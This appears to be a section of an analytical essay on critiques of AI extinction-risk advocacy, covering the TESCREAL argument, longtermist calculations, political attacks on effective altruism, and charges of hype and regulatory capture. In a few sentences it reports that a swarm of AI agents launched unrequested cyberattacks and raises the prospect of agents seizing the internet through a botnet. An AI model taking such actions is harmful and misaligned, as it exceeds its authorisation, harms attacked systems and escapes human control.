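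Present and catastrophic harms are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an MIT study published in June 2026 and involving 272 experts from 37 countries found that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk carried at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. Rogue superintelligence can't account for all 18. PPC Land nonetheless presented the finding as a correction to a debate fixated on science fiction.

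Richards and colleagues anticipate the "why not both" reply and answer part of it well. They agree that some measures serve both purposes, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. But other measures bring the two into conflict. Limiting the open release of AI models makes sense if the fear is an AI system spreading beyond human control. The same limits could make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly, both of which people worried about present harms want to prevent. A legislator who cares about both still has to choose, because a model either is or isn't available for anyone to download.

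They are right that legislative time is limited, but this doesn't establish what gets displaced. A bill on catastrophic risk might take the place of a bill on biased hiring software, or of one on fisheries. It might also bring the hiring bill forward by making legislators more interested in AI generally. California passed laws of both kinds in its 2025 session, though this doesn't show which other AI bills might have passed if members had had more time. Richards and colleagues accept that alarm about superintelligence could usefully draw policymakers to AI safety, but worry that such an emotive issue may backfire.

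Müller and Spielkamp raise a different objection, about method rather than time. They accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But they argue that no present harm can outweigh extinction in a calculation like Bostrom's, so doing both turns into putting extinction first. This is a fair objection to people who set priorities that way. It doesn't apply to those who are concerned about people alive now and can weigh extinction against other dangers in the ordinary way.

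Weighing extinction like any other risk requires some view of how likely it is, and the two sides disagree about this less than they seem to. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could happen but is improbable enough that society sensibly spends more on clean energy than on deflecting asteroids. They want some research on AI extinction to continue and object only to making it a global priority. Price weighs the same considerations but puts the emphasis on the danger. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". His argument does establish that *Nature*'s editors should have taken the danger seriously, but not how many committee hearings extinction should get compared with facial recognition.

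Whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues call it one after arguing at some length that extinction is very unlikely. A reader who disagrees with them about that will see the same hearings and grants as a sensible change of priorities, and counting headlines or dollars cannot settle who is right. Critics could instead argue that, even if the danger is real, warnings that lead to no protective measures use up time that could have produced some. To support this, they would have to look at what the warnings have led to, and the California law on catastrophic risk is at least one result that counts against them.

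## The charge that existential risk carries its founders' ideology

Some critics trace the attention paid to extinction to the beliefs of the people who first studied it. They argue that these founders held unusual views about what humans should become and how many there should be, and that anyone who adopts the language of existential risk takes on those views too. In Geuss's terms, the charge is mainly genetic, though its best-known version also includes claims about evidence and power.

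### The TESCREAL argument

That version is the work of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Gebru and Torres published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They set out to explain why so many organisations want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do any intellectual work a human can. Their argument mixes several kinds of claim:

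1. Seven movements share so many people and ideas that they form one bundle (historical).
2. Transhumanism, the backbone of the bundle, grew out of twentieth-century eugenics (historical).
3. The eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI (factual, about the present).
4. The bundle's vision of the future motivates much of the race to build AGI (causal).
5. The race produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability (causal, with a moral judgement inside it).
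6. Researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols (moral).

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres describes the seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings radically. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI system to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and cosmists want to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to thinking more clearly, not the philosophical school. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism. Torres thinks longtermism combines the others' themes into a single view of what the future should look like.

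Gebru and Torres first used the acronym to save space, because they could hardly mention an influential person without a paragraph of affiliations. Their main example is Nick Bostrom. According to Torres, Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates the singularity, and is a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he helped found longtermism.

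So many links in one career show that the movements' leaders overlap, but a typical member of one movement may reject the others. Globaia, an organisation that published a digest of the *First Monday* paper, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies by pointing to this gap. The bundle includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity and wants research paused indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share premises, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars, but Republicans and Democrats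 also share a belief in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting the rest, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres responds to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen by arguing that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there. That is a fair description of some of them, but it concedes a major disagreement, because that probability decides whether a government should stop the research or subsidise it. The category is useful for asking why neither side consults the public about a posthuman future, but almost useless for predicting what someone thinks about an AI bill.

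### Descent from eugenics

Torres divides eugenics into two waves. The first tried to change a population over generations by getting people with "desirable" traits to have more children and others to have fewer. The second aimed to modify people directly, first in response to genetic engineering in the 1970s and later to hopes for nanotechnology and AI. In Torres's account, first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism when they asked why they should stop at perfecting the human stock if they could create something better than human. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru had expected a subtle connection to AGI but found a direct one in Goertzel's writing about wanting to create "transhuman AGI".

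The history looks sound as far as it goes, but its implications are less clear. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics, and researchers who measure bias in algorithms still use their methods. First-wave eugenics was wrong because its supporters ranked human beings by worth and, in many places, sterilised people by force. Whether a voluntary treatment for ageing repeats either wrong depends on the treatment itself. Torres does think that "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice, but a critic can make that case without mentioning Huxley.

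The claim that the old prejudices persist would matter more, if true, because it concerns people working now. Torres's evidence is mostly a list of shocking statements. Leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a racist. The philosopher Peter Singer, an inspiration to effective altruists, co-wrote a book in the 1980s that defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Torres says such attitudes "pop up everywhere" for anyone who starts looking. But a search for the worst statements in a movement of tens of thousands of people will find some, and it can't show how common they are. To show that these attitudes are "widespread", Torres would need a representative sample and a comparison with other technical fields.

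### Whether the ideology drives the race

All the practical parts of the argument depend on its causal claim. Gebru recalls that when Elon Musk first compared AI to the devil, many people in the field laughed. Over the following years, she says, people with these beliefs took leading roles in funding and company-building, until she could no longer avoid them and felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

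Her account shows that the believers rose to prominence alongside AGI research, but not how much of that research's growth they caused. The prospect of selling a machine that does most human work would attract investors who had never heard of cosmism, and Brennan points out that many people who build AI haven't heard of any of these ideas. Ideology may explain who founded the early AGI companies better than it explains why the largest technology firms joined them. If those firms would be racing to build AGI anyway, discrediting longtermism would do little to slow them.

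The researcher Mollie Gleiberman goes further in *Effective Altruism*, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" through which leaders and funders present transhumanism as the natural extension of foreign aid. In her reading, they recast its optimism about technology as concern about safety and existential risk. Some donors who joined to fund malaria nets surely didn't expect the movement to take up digital minds. But a Trojan horse requires concealment, and much of what critics know about Bostrom's transhumanism comes from papers he published under his own name.

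The recommendation to work on defined tasks doesn't depend on the claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a drug or a bridge against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no defined use to test against. That reasoning would be awkward for AGI companies whatever their founders believed. The recommendation also brings the accusers close to Yudkowsky, one of the people they accuse. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants roughly the same.

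### A narrower criticism from inside the field

When Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of the study of existential risk, they belonged to the field's two best-known research centres, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They call the study of global catastrophes "vital" but object to the framework that dominates it, which they named the "techno-utopian approach".

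The approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most total well-being. In the book version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than by human extinction. Their criticism is epistemic, that the approach presents a value judgement as a technical term. Bostrom's definition supports this criticism because it includes permanent stagnation.

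The charge is limited, however, because extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation are disasters on nearly any moral view, and a researcher can study how they might happen without deciding what the best possible future looks like. The 2023 statement on AI concerned only extinction, so its signatories didn't need to accept the techno-utopian approach, though some may.

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's values don't represent those of most people. They find this odd in a discipline that speaks for all of humanity, and undemocratic because the approach suits elites who themselves contribute to the risks. One reply is that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject, and that malaria and schooling have their own advocates. This is a fair defense of research into causes, since volcanologists don't need representative values to be credible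 about volcanoes. The reply is much weaker when the same researchers decide which futures count as failures, or how much risk the public should bear to reach a better one.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Critics object most strongly to the results longtermists get when they count future people. Suppose a government can fund either a vaccination campaign that is certain to save a million people or a research programme that only lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion, or 10^-9. If the government uses Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, the research is worth 10^16 × 10^-9 = 10^7 lives, or ten million, which is ten times as many as the vaccines would save. If it counts only the eight billion people alive today, the research is worth 8 × 10^9 × 10^-9 = 8 lives, and the vaccines would save 125,000 times as many.

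A bigger imagined future makes the effect worse. Anyone who assumes that space settlements will multiply the future population by a thousand has to prefer the research to saving a billion people for certain. Yet nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk from a one-in-a-trillion reduction, which is worth a thousandth as much. The calculation therefore weighs certain deaths against a number that someone has more or less made up.

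Torres also objects on moral grounds that if the end is paradise, it is hard to see what would be "off the table" for protecting it. Gebru's objection is partly about temperament. More than ten years ago, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence should take priority because so many people will live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, and she already distrusted the movement's habit of reasoning about an abstract "global something" instead of the people nearby.

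Brennan replies that hardly anyone acts on such calculations. Philosophers call these arguments "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God, and generally treat them as paradoxes to be solved. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is large and close. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) reports in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than one in ten.

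At that level the calculation can leave out future people. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million living people. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) says in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that donors guided by evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, which comes to about $4,100 per life. At that price, saving eight million lives would justify spending $33 billion.

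This argument doesn't depend on transhumanism, longtermism or counting people not yet born, but it does depend on the 10% estimate and on some reason to think that spending can reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the money should probably go to mosquito nets instead.

Leaving out future people also weakens the case for delay. During a pause, some people alive now would die waiting for medicines that AI might have produced, which is Andreessen's complaint. The deaths from a ten-year pause are almost negligible compared with 10^16 future lives, but they matter more if only the living count. So a person can fear extinction for the sake of people alive now and still favour a shorter pause than a longtermist would.

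Brennan overstates the reply at one point, arguing that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is factual and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Brennan's own example suggests otherwise. Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. Given that figure, Brennan says, most people should perhaps give climate change somewhat more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. The probability is the same, so the philosophy must account for the difference. In the vaccine example, a government that counts future people should choose the research over the vaccines if it reduces the risk by more than one in ten billion, while a government that doesn't count them should do so only if the reduction is above one in 8,000. Between those two figures, the choice depends on a person's ethics. Above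 both, ethics hardly matters, and Hubinger's estimate would put any programme with a modest chance of success in that range.

Brennan's evidence about conduct is more reassuring. Large funders in the movement give money to help both present and future people, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in effective altruism, consistently advises against harmful jobs. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, committed an enormous fraud, but other members condemned it. Many members talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning they stop following an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop. Critics are entitled to find that worrying in people who want to advise governments, even if members have so far behaved much like everyone else.

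### The AI safety community

Research on the AI safety community is mostly descriptive. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that ideas from effective altruism and longtermism are foundational to the field. A newcomer might find the subject through a career adviser, learn the arguments on a forum and then win a prize for extending them. Members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring these ideas with them.

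This is a good account of how a belief could spread further than the evidence for it warrants, but it isn't evidence that one did. Physicists also train their successors, give them prizes and send them into government. Telling the two cases apart would require checking whether the community rewards people who find mistakes in its central claims and whether its forecasts come true.

Survey figures support Cremer and Kemp's point about representativeness. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8% were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. Effective altruists overlap with AI safety researchers but aren't the same group.

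Duncan's essay, a long history of the rationalists, comes closest to ethnography. He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly five hundred people, including some employees of AI organisations, sang and listened to readings as the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest moment, the organiser's voice broke as he told them he didn't think they were going to make it. Duncan holds that we need to understand the people who make the warnings to judge how serious the warnings are.

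The social history of the idea of existential risk helps in judging testimony, though not arguments. Much of the public case consists of estimates, such as "above one in ten", that outsiders can't check and have to take on trust. If five hundred people got their estimates from the same forum, their agreement is far weaker evidence than that of five hundred people who worked separately.

A shared source also makes outsiders' opinions more valuable, and many outsiders are worried. Forlini reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Singer puts the number of effective altruists worldwide in the tens of thousands, and Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, reports that most Americans have never heard of them. So people can fear AI without holding the ideology. The poll can't show that this fear arose independently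 of the ideology, since the public may have picked it up from the movement's warnings without learning where they came from. Experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had careers in the field long before effective altruism existed, are better evidence of independence.

Criticism based on membership in effective altruism needs a better way to decide who belongs, because membership is open to dispute. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, though many of the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, counts Dario Amodei "among the very first EAs".

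### The right's version

In 2026 the Trump administration began attacking the same movement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was the first to do so, during a dispute with Anthropic over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives".

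The attacks multiplied in September, when Amodei suggested pacing AI development and technology shares fell. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, describes a 16 September post from an account linked to the Department of War. The post declared, over a picture of Trump with a raised fist, that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The wording "Americanism, not effective altruism" is better attested. Scribner had already quoted it on 15 September, and Futrelle says it accompanied a similar picture. Mathur may have seen a second post, or misdated the first and quoted a different part of it.

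The post was part of a campaign. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he saw as a bid for power by "globalist institutions". Singer mentions an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families", presumably a reference to its concern for animals.

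These arguments about AI are weaker than Gebru and Torres's. A slogan about Americanism gives no reason to think AI systems are safe. The administration also makes the strategic argument that slowing down would let China get ahead, but that is a drawback of caution and has no bearing on how large the danger is. Trump addressed the danger directly when he told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax", but he offered no evidence.

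The best argument on this side concerns authority. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, a newsletter article hostile to Anthropic, accepts effective altruism as a philosophy but objects to people who think their moral calculations entitle them to override constitutional processes. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's worry about an unrepresentative group setting priorities for everyone, although they want more people to have a say, whereas Hegseth wanted the decision for his own department. The objection also fits this dispute poorly, because a supplier that declines to sell on a customer's terms is not overriding a constitutional process.

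Some critics on both sides also share the moral premise that people aren't quantities to add up. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, attacks the "human cost" of effective altruism and of what Atwell calls AI-driven morality. Gebru, who dislikes treating people as abstractions, might agree with much of the column, though with little else that Townhall publishes.

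Beyond this, these critics mostly share only a target. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Sacks sees the movement as an obstacle to the same industry. Futrelle, writing on the left, dismisses Sacks's story as a conspiracy theory and thinks the movement's real excesses are far worse than its fear of AI. Torres called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in the week of the Pentagon's post, but wants AI research halted, whereas the post promised that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!"

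Gebru and Torres's theory makes the alliance even stranger, because Andreessen and the accelerationists, who support the administration's position on AI, belong to the TESCREAL bundle as much as Yudkowsky does. On that theory, the Pentagon had taken one side in a dispute within the bundle.

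## The charge that the warnings serve companies and donors

Other critics focus on what people gain by warning of extinction more than on what those people believe. AI companies employ many of the people who give these warnings, and a few rich donors fund much of the research on the danger. Critics base three different accusations on these facts and often treat them as one.

The hype charge is that the warnings advertise the product, since an AI system powerful enough to end civilisation would presumably also be useful to businesses. The capture charge is that AI companies spread fear to win rules that keep rivals out, which would be regulatory capture, where regulation serves the firms it ought to restrain. The donor charge is that philanthropists manufactured the alarm by paying people to raise it.

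In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the venture capitalist Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies that need to raise trillions of dollars have to make their product look revolutionary, and that "this is why they started talking about p-doom", meaning the probability that AI kills everyone. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make an academic version of this argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, saying that anyone who claims a technology could destroy civilisation also vouches for its power, and so for its market value. To support the charge, a critic needs evidence that warnings bring in customers or investors, and that people with nothing to sell are less worried.

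Two well-known computer scientists made this charge in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Meta gave its models away and Ng invested in AI start-ups. Supporting the charge requires evidence that a company sought a rule, that the rule would burden its rivals more than the company itself, and that the warnings helped get it passed.

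David Sacks makes the charge that the warnings serve donors when he speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He has to show that donors' money changed what people said or believed. If it only paid people who were already worried, the warnings would still reflect their own views.

### September 2026

All three charges came up within a week in September 2026, after concern inside the companies had already become public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

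On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he denied these fears were a "marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

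Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the difference. American opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, so Coxon had a readier audience, and people tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they see it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the number of views is not evidence for or against his argument.

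Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon's thread quickly drew suspicion. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the case made by Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw the thread as the start of a sophisticated public relations operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Thayer found that people who fear extinction from AI had shared the posts in the first minutes, when attention does most to spread a post. He added that these people and the AI companies got money from some of the same sources. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fund work on AI risk and have also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk replied that someone had been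 preparing the ground for this "psy op" for a long time.

People who think AI may kill everyone would share such a post immediately whether or not anyone had planned it, so the early sharing fits both explanations. A draft circulated in advance, or a payment to Coxon, would be much better evidence of a plan. Thayer's theory also fits poorly with the idea that the warnings protect Anthropic, because regulating AI out of existence would cost Moskovitz and Tallinn their investments.

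Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that on 11 September, Sacks and his co-hosts on the technology podcast *All-In* took up the theory and suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He had said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei wanted companies to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network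 of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever other companies did, while the second and third depended on cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing, and so did Musk, days after calling the alarm a psy op. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes Musk as then saying "I think we should believe them" about the employees who were warning about their own models.

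Sacks answered Amodei on 13 September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted AI kept in check by product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause, rather than by a system of government approval. On 14 September Trump dismissed the warnings in a series of posts as a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He repeated this by telephone that day to the audience at an *All-In* conference. Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

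Sacks's advice to slow down makes little sense if the danger is invented, unless he meant to call the companies' bluff. That would be a reasonable challenge, because a company that really fears its own product can make some sacrifices without waiting for a law.

### Whether danger sells

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is the best-known reply to the hype charge. Scott Alexander, a blogger with long-standing ties to the rationalist community, argues in it that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell.

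For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most had no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. But it would have to be much lower to fit Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that the main proponents of catastrophic risk are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading companies. Their evidence is a description of the public debate and a list of headlines, which show who gets quoted rather than who is worried.

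Alexander overstates his case when he says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google for a decade, and Alexander himself describes Hinton's resignation. Hinton did keep issuing warnings after he left, which helps Alexander's argument.

On the second point, Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In early 2015, several months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

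These dates rule out the simplest version of the hype charge, in which executives made up the danger to sell a product. They are consistent with a subtler version, in which investors preferred founders who talked about AI as world-changing, including founders who were sincerely afraid of it. The fear would then have helped those founders raise money without anyone lying. In Geuss's terms this is a functional explanation, and testing it means looking at what investors did.

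Investors did not reward the warnings in September, and technology shares fell after Amodei's essay. The day before the essay appeared, Altman cancelled OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public that year, citing "everything happening with [AI] safety" and calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Someone using fear to attract investors would be unlikely to cancel the sale when the fear was at its height. However, this is one episode, and vague talk of immense power could still attract investment in calmer times, even if a specific warning followed by demands for regulation deters it.

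Amodei also passed up a chance to promote Anthropic by stressing the danger of AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains about this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares writes that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and later put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high". Soares thinks Amodei plays the danger down in public, while McNamee thinks the industry plays it up, and they may both be right about different audiences. But a company that talks more softly to television viewers than its alignment lead does on X is not behaving as the hype charge predicts.

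### What the companies asked legislators for

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to check, because companies lobby on particular bills. If large AI companies wanted safety rules to hold back smaller rivals, one would expect them to have supported such rules when legislators proposed them.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, so critics had good reason to suspect that he wanted to shield OpenAI from competition. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had planned to use licensing to keep out competitors, it had given up the plan within two years.

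The first big test of this charge was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI said the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California and that the federal government should write the rules. Anthropic asked for narrower enforcement. After legislators made some of the changes it wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

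SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met certain federal or European standards. Meta announced a political committee for California elections while the bill was pending, but called the final law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz objected to states regulating how companies develop AI, and Google opposed the bill mostly through trade groups.

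New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after cutting it back, imposes similar duties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had complained that an earlier version was too broad and might endanger smaller companies, which fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic is trying to crush them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law. The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Meta, had called the bill unworkable, and trade groups that represent Google also lobbied against it. Andreessen Horowitz helped pay for a campaign against the bill's sponsor, the state legislator Alex Bores.

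Most of the industry would rather have no state laws of this kind. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. That March, OpenAI and Google had each asked the White House for federal law to override state rules on advanced models, and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted to limit the states' role. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times*. According to Woolf, Republican governors, left-wing Democrats and populists such as Steve Bannon joined to defeat it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

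This record counts heavily against the capture charge as Ng and LeCun made it. OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies whose leaders LeCun named, mostly resisted the rules their warnings were supposedly meant to produce. The laws also exempt small firms from their heaviest duties. SB 53 reserves these for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up trying to compete with Anthropic is exempt from them until its revenue passes that threshold. If capture means companies bending policy to their own advantage, the campaign to override state laws is a better example than the warnings.

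Anthropic is the exception, and the charge against it needs a separate argument. A law requiring a safety framework adds less work for a company that already publishes one than for a rival that has to write one. Anthropic could therefore gain from SB 53 at the expense of other large companies, even though start-ups are exempt. The gain is probably small because the law's duties are light.

### Who gains from slowing down

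Amodei's pacing plan has much higher stakes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed limiting the pace of development. The leading company benefits if every company has to slow down by the same amount. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

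Competition law is another reason for care, because an agreement between rival firms to limit what they produce is usually called a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An agreement to slow down could protect the public and still keep prices high, so legislators would need to write the terms rather than just approve whatever the companies had negotiated.

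McNamee goes further. According to Legum, he told a television interviewer that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" because cheap Chinese models were shrinking their market, and that they wanted the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety. Amodei does support restrictions that would hurt Chinese competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks the United States to maintain export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who believed that would ask for export controls even without shares in an AI company, so the request is weak evidence about his motive.

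The same problem affects most of what Anthropic asks for. Suppose two companies each want both to slow down, but each fears slowing down alone. A sincere company in that position would ask for a rule binding everyone, and so would a cynical one hoping to lock in its lead. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company has less reason to make them.

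Anthropic has made some safety commitments. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first, and the evaluators had started work by November. Legum, writing in September, called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the end of November the company had delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". It is at least a real sacrifice, since a rival can release a better model in that time. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a model was held back for safety or was not ready.

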